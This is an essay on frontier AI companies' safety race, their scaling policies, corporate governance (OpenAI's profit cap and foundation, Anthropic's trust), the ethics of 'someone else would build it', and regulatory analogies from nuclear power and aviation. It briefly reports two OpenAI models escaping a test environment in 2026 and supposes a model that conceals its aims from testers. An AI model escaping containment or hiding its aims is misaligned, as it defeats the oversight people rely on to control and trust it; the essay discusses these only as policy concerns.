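Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Anthropic went first, but it shares the credit with independent researchers, who had helped develop the idea, and with the British government, which had been asking companies for such policies.

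Amodei calls this sort of copying a "Race to the Top". To encourage it, he asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

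Amodei is not a neutral judge of his own strategy, so concessions from a critic are more persuasive. CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, but grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

But copying the best company helps only as much as its practices do. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's grades partly support his view, because Anthropic had the better overall mark but only a D+ for existential safety.

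Some safety work also speeds up the race. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. They intended it partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which follows instructions and has hundreds of millions of users.

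### What rivals answered

Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced a competing chatbot within three months, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

This story supports both sides of the argument. Anthropic's restraint delayed the public arrival of chatbots by a few months at most, which suggests that one company can't hold the others back. But OpenAI's release sent its competitors rushing to respond, so a single company can certainly make the rest move faster. Something similar happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model and Altman responded that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

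Critics say that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier forward. In March 2024, the company released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Amodei now acknowledges "a real tension", because a leading company can pull others towards better practices more forcefully, but its lead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully.

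That footnote weakens the case for leading. If Anthropic could keep most of its influence from second place, it could speed up AI development less without giving up much of the benefit. Mowshowitz makes the same objection. The defence is therefore a better argument for having a careful company near the front than for having that company set the pace.

Askell and colleagues cite research on technological races which found that a company far ahead of its nearest rival has less reason to trade safety for speed. A leader could also pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 believes this is Anthropic's real plan, but expects the lead to be less than a month. In the example above, an extra month of preparation removed half a point of risk, a quarter of what the company had added by speeding everyone up.

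### Promises that depended on rivals

Anthropic's original policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more dangerous before it had the right safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what all developers do and a company that slows down alone falls behind.

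Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* repeats. Anthropic's new policy has non-binding safety goals, regular risk reports, and some outside review. It also lists safeguards that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic raised $30bn in the same month.

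A personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a contract. But a promise to pause that lapses when competitors don't pause is worth little, because competition was the main reason to want the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still thinks people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

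The other companies have similar records. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team leading a four-year effort to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later. In April 2025, it wrote that it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later.

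The companies have also taken some costly steps without waiting for one another. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus also discloses that Anthropic delayed a new model to protect it better against theft.

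Mowshowitz understood the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. A month later, Anthropic went slightly further. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that it will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had already paused training of its most advanced models (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

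So a company can slow down alone by a few weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of its announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors would tolerate. Amodei thinks a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but that would be much harder for a company to do alone.

### Signing, leaving and staying

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, employees of the frontier companies wrote to the US government asking it to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts more than 1,100 signatories, somewhat fewer than other reports do, and notes that they included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

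Someone can consistently sign such a letter and go back to work on the next model, because they can prefer that everybody slow down and still think it useless to slow down alone. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation is easier in such cases under five conditions: companies trust one another, share the gains from cooperating, share the losses if nobody cooperates, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, and gain little by cheating. AI companies would share the losses from a catastrophe, but they don't trust one another much, and a company that waits while others continue could lose a great deal. It therefore helps if outsiders can check that everyone has slowed down.

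In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers in October to do more than sign letters. He had once told himself that the dangers were remote, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He accepts there are "real reasons to continue" inside a company, above all its information and resources. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. His alternative is LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200m to it, compared with Anthropic's $800bn of computing contracts.

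Replaceability matters for employees too. If a cautious researcher leaves and a less cautious one replaces her, her departure may do harm. An employee who stays can also fix faults in the models that millions of people use. The public paid attention to Hubinger and Marks partly because they still worked at Anthropic and could see what was happening there.

On the other hand, good safety researchers are scarce, so a company may not be able to replace one who leaves, and the researcher can do similar work elsewhere. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that he was moving to METR, which evaluates the companies' systems from outside. Amodei's account of recruitment also gives Bengio some support, because if companies change their practices when a few candidates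 turn them down, they should also notice when respected staff leave.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It," a 1975 paper by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, describes a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover thought it absurd that the second method could be innocent.

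A company that adds only slightly to the risk is in a similar position to one of the bandits, because even a slight increase means millions of expected deaths.

Each bandit takes something that would otherwise have stayed in the bowl, whereas the companies argue that somebody else would build the AI anyway. Suppose three equally careless companies together create a 10% risk. With only two of them operating, the risk would be 9.5%, and with only one it would be 9%. Each can truthfully say that it adds only half a percentage point, yet the risk would fall by 10 points if all three stopped. If each company answered only for the risk it adds, together they would answer for 1.5 points and nobody would answer for the other 8.5.

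Courts have faced this problem with fires. In 1920, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a railway whose fire had merged with another before it burned a man's property. The railway was liable even if the other fire would have burned the property anyway. Otherwise, two careless people could each avoid liability by blaming the other's fire. Similarly, marginal risk is a measure of what would change if one company withdrew, but it is a poor way to divide blame among all of them.

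The British philosopher Bernard Williams asked how accepting the argument affects a person. In 1973, he imagined George, a young chemist in poor health with a family to support. A colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with much greater zeal.

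If results are all that matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams objected that this overlooks a person's special responsibility for what he himself does. He thought a person can't treat his deepest commitments as one more item to weigh against what other people might do, and that asking George to drop them whenever a worse candidate appears attacks his integrity.

This describes a reluctant safety researcher much better than it describes the founders. Building AI is the founders' own project, and nobody is asking them to act against a belief that they shouldn't do it. Williams also accepted that integrity has limits. In his other famous example, a captain will have 20 prisoners shot unless a traveller called Jim shoots one himself, which would save the other 19. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. If a careful company could reliably cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it would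 save 400 million lives in expectation, and a wish to keep out of the business would be a weak reason to refuse. But Jim knows what will happen if he does nothing, while an AI company has to guess whether it is even making things better or worse.

### When is the lesser evil allowed?

Many philosophers and legal systems accept that someone may cause harm to prevent much worse harm. A man lost in a blizzard, for example, may break into an empty cabin. The usual conditions are that the harm he prevents is clearly greater, that he has no less harmful way to prevent it, and that he didn't cause the emergency. The *Model Penal Code* includes a defence of this kind, but a person who recklessly created the emergency can't use it against a charge of recklessness.

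If a careful AI company lowers the total risk, it lowers it for everyone, so it isn't sacrificing some people to save others. But the company has to show that it does lower the risk, and the evidence for that is mixed.

The company also has to show that milder measures wouldn't be enough, such as staying slightly behind the leaders, evaluating other companies' models, or campaigning for regulation. Anthropic argues that safety researchers need the most capable models and that commercial success gives the company influence. Both arguments are plausible, but they support having access to frontier models more than being the first to build them.

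The last condition is awkward for companies that helped start the race. OpenAI can hardly claim that it had no part in causing the rush that followed ChatGPT. Anthropic has a better claim to have found the race already under way, because it didn't exist when Amodei worked on GPT-3 and it held Claude back in 2022. But that claim gets weaker each time Anthropic releases the most capable model in the world.

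### Does the defence cover the profit?

Suppose a man sees an unlocked bicycle and correctly believes that someone will steal it within the hour. He may take it home to keep it safe, but he may not sell it and keep the money, even though the owner would have lost it anyway.

The law sometimes makes people pay for damage they were justified in causing. In 1905, a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the court agreed that the crew had acted sensibly, but made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage because the ship had been saved at the dock owner's expense. Similarly, even if a company is justified in building frontier AI because someone else would build it anyway, it may still owe compensation to the people it endangers.

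If the company really makes the world safer, it is reasonable to pay it for that work, as we pay firefighters. A frontier laboratory also needs more money than donors could supply, so it has to offer investors a return. The argument that someone else would build the technology anyway therefore justifies as much profit as the company needs to attract capital and staff and to stay careful.

It doesn't obviously cover anything beyond that. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which suggests that they would do the same work for a fifth of the reward. Investors are harder to judge. The company's value rose from $380bn in February 2026 to about $1.6tn in November, partly because it raised more money. The February investors would probably have accepted a smaller gain, but they also took the risk that the company would fail. If a government later took the excess gain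 without warning, the next careful company might struggle to raise money.

### A duty to seek rules for everyone

Suppose a factory owner says he would gladly fit a filter, but doing so would bankrupt him because his competitors don't have one. If the government proposes to make every factory fit a filter, he should support it. If he lobbies against it, competition wasn't his real reason. An AI company that says it can't slow down alone is in the same position, so it should support binding rules that would slow every company down.

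Anthropic has done more of this than its rivals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic believed the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. Quartz (2026) adds that Anthropic wanted several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It rejected an immediate pause by one company, which would only change who leads. Amodei has since outlined legislation that would limit the pace of all American developers. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should decide the rules, and by September it was talking to Anthropic and Google about a pause.

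Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent. While OpenAI and Google fought California's safety bill in 2024, Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's November essay is better on this point, since he now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

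A company can't be blamed if it campaigns honestly for a rule and the government refuses. Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. But a company could make its support worthless by asking for an agreement so complete that it will never happen. If it won't slow down until China does, and nobody can verify what China is doing, it will always have an excuse to keep going. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If so, competition from China is no reason to oppose a moderate limit on American companies.

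Stopping alone might also help bring about such rules. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* is a fictional account of Anthropic doing so, and its writer argues in a comment that it is "crazy" to assume a lone pause would achieve nothing. A story isn't evidence of how governments would react. But Coxon's resignation alone caused widespread alarm, and a company that gave up billions of dollars because it thought its next model was too dangerous would be much harder to dismiss as a marketing stunt.

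## Can a company be set up so that profit does not decide?

A company that supports binding rules still has to decide what to do until a government passes them. When the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set up their companies, they tried to prepare for this by giving people who don't profit from the business some power over people who do.

A company's structure can limit how much investors and staff gain, which addresses the complaint that they get rich by putting other people in danger. It can also give the power to stop a release to someone who loses nothing by stopping it, which matters more if the worry is that money distorts judgement. Neither measure helps much unless it holds when a great deal of money is at stake.

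### OpenAI's profit cap

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity. Its goal was to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026). But a charity has no shares to sell, and the directors soon decided that donations would never pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit company that the charity controlled. Microsoft invested $1bn and later committed up to $13bn.

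Investors and employees in the new company could receive profits only up to a multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for the first investors, so one who put in $10m could receive at most $1bn. If her share of the profits came to $3bn, the charity would get the other $2bn. OpenAI said it expected to set lower multiples later. It also warned investors that it would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

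Very few investments return 100 times the money, so the cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Its founders had that case in mind. But the Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI would let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

The cap also did little to make the company careful. Until investors reached the cap, they would keep every extra dollar of their share, so they had the same reason as any other shareholder to want a quick release. By the time they reached the cap, the company would already have built the models that people fear.

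### Altman's removal and return

The charity's board tried to use its control on 17 November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted partly because they worried he was rushing products out, but allow that the directors may simply have disliked him.

On paper, OpenAI's board was in a very strong position. Its members chose their own successors, investors couldn't remove them, and their only legal duty appears to have been to the charity's mission. When the company's chief strategy officer objected that the directors couldn't have a duty to let the company die, one of them answered that its destruction could be "consistent with the board's mission".

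The board reversed Altman's removal within five days. Microsoft, which had learned of the removal only minutes before the public did, announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman. On 22 November the board announced that Altman would return and that all but one of its members would step down.

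This was partly because many employees were loyal to Altman and the board had explained very little. But many also held shares, and investors had been about to buy some of them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86bn. If the company had collapsed, those shares would have been worth nothing.

The power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker if he can take the staff to a competitor within a week. OpenAI's own documents could not have prevented that, because they didn't bind Microsoft.

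Fried and Reiter compare the episode with a dispute at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions in market value, and in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell there. At OpenAI, Altman stayed and several of the researchers most concerned with safety eventually left. Fried and Reiter conclude that such boards can be "worse than useless", since both boards hurt or endangered investors and got the opposite of what they wanted.

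Two cases don't prove much, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of them. The harm to investors is also a weak objection, because a board of this kind exists to put the public's safety ahead of their returns. OpenAI's directors failed by their own standards, which is a more serious problem.

### What replaced the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to abolish the cap on investors' gains and make the charity a shareholder without control. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap, so the cap lasted until OpenAI needed money from an investor who objected to it.

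The charity's control lasted longer, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California had to approve any decision to give it up. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end that control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, and the charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of it. The foundation can get more shares if the company's value reaches a set level. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and staff held the remaining 47%.

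Whether the charity did well out of this depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the caps of all the investors and employees added up to C, and the company eventually pays out V. Leaving aside the extra shares, the charity would have received V − C under the cap, or nothing if V was below C. It now receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when

V = C ÷ 0.74,

or about 1.35 times the total of the caps. If the caps came to $1tn, the charity would get the following.

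| Total paid out | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5tn | nothing | $0.13tn |
| $1tn | nothing | $0.26tn |
| $1.5tn | $0.5tn | $0.39tn |
| $10tn | $9tn | $2.6tn |

The new arrangement is better for the foundation if OpenAI is merely a huge success, but far worse if AI transforms the economy, which is the outcome the profit cap was designed for. It also gives the foundation a reason to want the share price to rise. At the $1.25tn valuation reported in November 2026, its original 26% stake would be worth $325bn, or less if later share sales have diluted it.

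In return for not objecting, the two attorneys general set conditions:

- When directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation appoints every director of the company. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any year, but only with two-thirds of their votes.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block anything the company does that bears on safety or security.
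- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

These terms are strict, but largely the same people apply them at both the foundation and the company. All but one of the foundation's directors initially also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Altman had picked the current board. Fried told her he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for easier terms if the structure got in the way of a share sale.

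An investor can persuade a company's directors to drop a promise, but OpenAI would also need a public official's agreement. That makes the foundation's control harder for investors to remove than the cap was, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use that control well. California alleges in its suit over the July 2026 break-in that OpenAI knowingly went without proper safeguards. If so, the committee failed to use its power to prevent this.

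### Musk's lawsuit

Musk put $38m into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a money-making business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He asked the court to undo the reorganisation and remove both men from their posts. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats a CNBC report that he also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180bn in "ill-gotten gains".

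In May 2026, after a trial of about three weeks, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the finding disposed of both his claims, which were that OpenAI's founders had breached a charitable trust and had unjustly enriched themselves. The court therefore never decided whether the founders had done wrong and should give up any gains. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported. PBS reported that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

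Musk's lawsuit gives neither side much support on whether OpenAI's conversion was ethical. OpenAI's founders said Musk had known of their plans all along, and he owned a competing AI company by the time he sued. But the case suggests that supporters are an unreliable check on what happens to a charity. Musk acted too late and changed nothing, whereas the attorneys general kept the charity in control by acting before the restructuring.

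### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

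Directors of an ordinary company can also give up some profit, as long as they can describe it as good for the business in the long run. They get into trouble if they are too open about other motives. In 2010, a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, because its founder and its chief executive had adopted it to keep the site a community service rather than to make as much money as possible. Directors of a public benefit corporation can delay a model for the public's sake and say openly that this is why, even if the delay costs the company billions.

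The law permits such a sacrifice but rarely requires it. Directors meet their duty to balance the three interests if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and don't make a decision that no sensible person would approve. Fried and Reiter point out that directors have no guidance from the statute or the courts on what to do when the three interests conflict. A board that released a dangerous model early could say it had weighed the danger against the benefit to patients whom the model would help.

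The people in danger can't challenge that decision under this law, because only shareholders can enforce the duty. The software firm SoftwareSeni gives the threshold for suing as 2% of the shares or $2m worth, and in a listed company the smaller amount is enough. For Anthropic, $2m is about one 800,000th of the company, so a great many pension funds could sue. But they have little reason to, because a shareholder who sued the company for caring too much about profit would pay legal fees to lower her own returns, and any damages would go to the company. Delaware created this kind of corporation in 2013, and the lack of guidance from its courts suggests that shareholders have seldom sued.

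A public benefit corporation can give up that status. Since 2020, Delaware has let a simple majority of shareholders approve the change, unless the company's charter requires a larger one. The status does not limit profit or give anyone new power over the company, but it does give some legal protection to directors who already want to be careful.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns, but its structure does more to separate money from votes. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither can vote those shares on general matters. The same restriction applies to the $26bn of shares that Anthropic sold to business partners in November. Public shareholders can vote, but together they can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes.

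The seven founders jointly own a company that holds one special share with the other 50.1% of the votes. The share pays nothing, and selling more stock can't dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the public's votes. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

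The founders' majority elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, through another special share. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. A fifth place was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for judging whether a model is safe.

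The trustees can choose directors, but they can't give the company orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They also haven't always chosen directors promptly. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, entitled to break a tie, so the trust had no working majority during those months.

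*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes how shareholders can override it if a large enough majority agrees. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and consider it the best feature of the design, because trustees who might lose their power won't push investors too far. For anyone worried about catastrophe, this is a serious weakness, because trustees are most likely to face removal over safety decisions that cost investors a great deal, which are the ones that need protection. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes trustees more likely to do too little.

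Their paper describes the trust as it was before the share sale. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. They know the danger well, but they also own many shares.

### Who could stop a dangerous release?

Suppose Anthropic's tests show that a new model sometimes conceals its aims. Customers are waiting for it, and a three-month delay would cost $10bn.

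If Amodei wanted to delay a model, investors couldn't make him release it. They can't outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors, and according to the S-1 they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. This is the structure's greatest strength. At most listed companies, a chief executive who gave up $10bn because of a danger that shareholders didn't believe in could lose his job.

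If Amodei wanted to go ahead, the four directors chosen by the trust could outvote the other three and order a delay or dismiss him. If those four backed him, the trustees could replace them, but that takes time, and a company can release a model in an afternoon. The trustees would also have to know about the problem. Before the share sale, Anthropic had to warn the trust in advance of certain actions, but the examples loops gives are transfers of a powerful model or of most of the company's shares, not releases to customers.

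Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the trust or the foundation. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and its founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. In 2023, Google merged the lab with its other main AI research group. Demis Hassabis can recommend a delay, but he answers to Google's chief executive, who answers to the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

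| Company | Who could stop a release that its chief executive wanted | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board, or the foundation's safety committee | The foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board |
| Anthropic | The board, with four of its seven members chosen by the trust | The trustees, by replacing those four. Founders and employees together can overrule the trustees |
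| Google DeepMind | Google's chief executive, or Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, who hold most of Alphabet's votes |

OpenAI has the strongest formal checks of the three companies. It is the only one with a committee that can veto a release on safety grounds and a public official who can step in if the company ignores its mission. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business than OpenAI's foundation is, but they have less power over a particular decision. Google has neither of OpenAI's checks, but it makes enormous profits from advertising, so it can afford to wait longer than a company that depends on its next model.

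The table leaves out the employees, who decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023 without any votes. They could do the same for safety by refusing to work on a release. It also leaves out suppliers, whom Anthropic will have to pay whether or not its next model is safe. Zinner reports that $70.7bn of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year from the end of September 2026, out of a total he puts at roughly $900bn. Some suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner found no sign that any of them had used those rights to pressure the company.

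For now, the company could survive a delay of a few months, though it would be expensive. It had $131bn before the share sale and expected to keep about $117bn from it, enough to cover that year's commitments more than three times over. A delay of several years would be harder to survive, because the company has ordered computing power on the assumption that its revenue will keep growing. Nobody yet knows whether the trust would keep profit from deciding in that situation. Fried told Gioino that he would want to see the trust operate for 10 or 15 years first.

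Even a trust that worked perfectly would govern only one company. Fried and Reiter expect that if a company with such a safeguard passes up a profitable opportunity, competitors without one will rush to take it.

### A promise to share the winnings

A company could keep its structure and promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinary. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, proposed this in 2020 and called it the Windfall Clause. The company would sign a binding contract years in advance, before anyone knew which company would succeed. Signing that early would cost little, because most companies would never owe anything.

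The proposal measures a company's annual profits as a share of world output. In its illustrative version, the company gives none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

With world output at about $120tn, the first threshold is $120bn a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $7.5bn a year, a sixteenth of the threshold. Alphabet earned roughly $130bn in 2025, mostly from advertising, so it would have owed about $100m. A company that made $2.4tn in a year would owe 1% of $1.08tn and 20% of $1.2tn, or $251bn in all.

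The $251bn would be a huge sum for a charity, but the company would keep almost 90% of its profit. Shared equally, the $251bn would give each person on Earth $31. If a life is valued at $1 million, that would compensate each person for a risk of death of about one in 32,000. A company that keeps so much of its profit would also still have a strong incentive to win, though the proposal's supporters hope that companies would race less if the winner had to share. Higher rates would have more effect, but fewer companies would agree to them.

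The contract would also be difficult to enforce. A company that earned 2% of the world's output could pay for excellent lawyers and a lot of political influence. OpenAI's cap was a similar promise, and it ended after six years, before the company had made enough money for the cap to matter. A windfall clause would be more secure if someone outside the company could sue to enforce it, as the attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its conditions.

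The clause does not change who makes decisions about safety. A reckless company could comply with it fully, and would owe nothing for the risks it took before its profits reached the threshold.

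## On what terms may other dangerous industries make money?

Competitors can ignore one company's safeguards, so governments that want a dangerous industry to be careful usually set rules for every firm in it. Nuclear power stations, airliners and medicines can all kill people who trusted somebody else to make them safe. Companies profit from all three, and the law doesn't cap their profits because of the danger. But they can't start selling until a regulator accepts their evidence that the product is safe enough. A drug company can spend a billion dollars on a medicine and earn nothing because the last trial went badly, so its investors have good reason to find out early whether the medicine is dangerous.

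### Nuclear power

To get a licence to run a reactor, an American company has to buy the insurance that the Price-Anderson Act requires and justify its application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a detailed analysis of how the plant could fail and what would happen if it did. The commission's engineers check the analysis, an independent committee of experts reviews it, and local people can ask for a hearing.

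Even a licence doesn't always allow a company to start its reactor. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia received theirs in 2012, but they couldn't load fuel into the first of two new reactors until August 2022, when the commission confirmed that they had built it as promised. They began selling electricity from it in 2023.

In 1986 the commission set two safety goals for nuclear plants. Accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's ordinary risk of accidental death, and running it should add no more than 0.1% to local people's risk of dying from cancer. Americans then had roughly a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows an extra risk of about one in two million a year. Nobody could check that by counting deaths around one plant, so the commission uses targets that engineers can work with, such as serious damage to a reactor's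 core no more than once in 10,000 years of running.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the limits British regulators set for each plant. A yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is "unacceptable", and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth.

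### Airliners

For American airliners, the chance of a failure that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer agrees on a list of requirements with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and shows by calculation, ground tests and test flights that the design meets each one. The FAA must also approve the factory, and every aircraft needs its own certificate before it carries passengers.

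A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers can't test for that long. Instead, they calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the parts. If each of three hydraulic systems fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are unconnected, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. The weak point is the assumption that the failures are unconnected. In 1989 an engine in the tail of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once, and 112 people died.

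The process also depends on the regulator checking the company's work, but the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of this on its behalf. Boeing underestimated the danger of a fault in the 737 MAX's new flight-control software because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the model for 20 months, which contributed to Boeing's costs of about $20bn.

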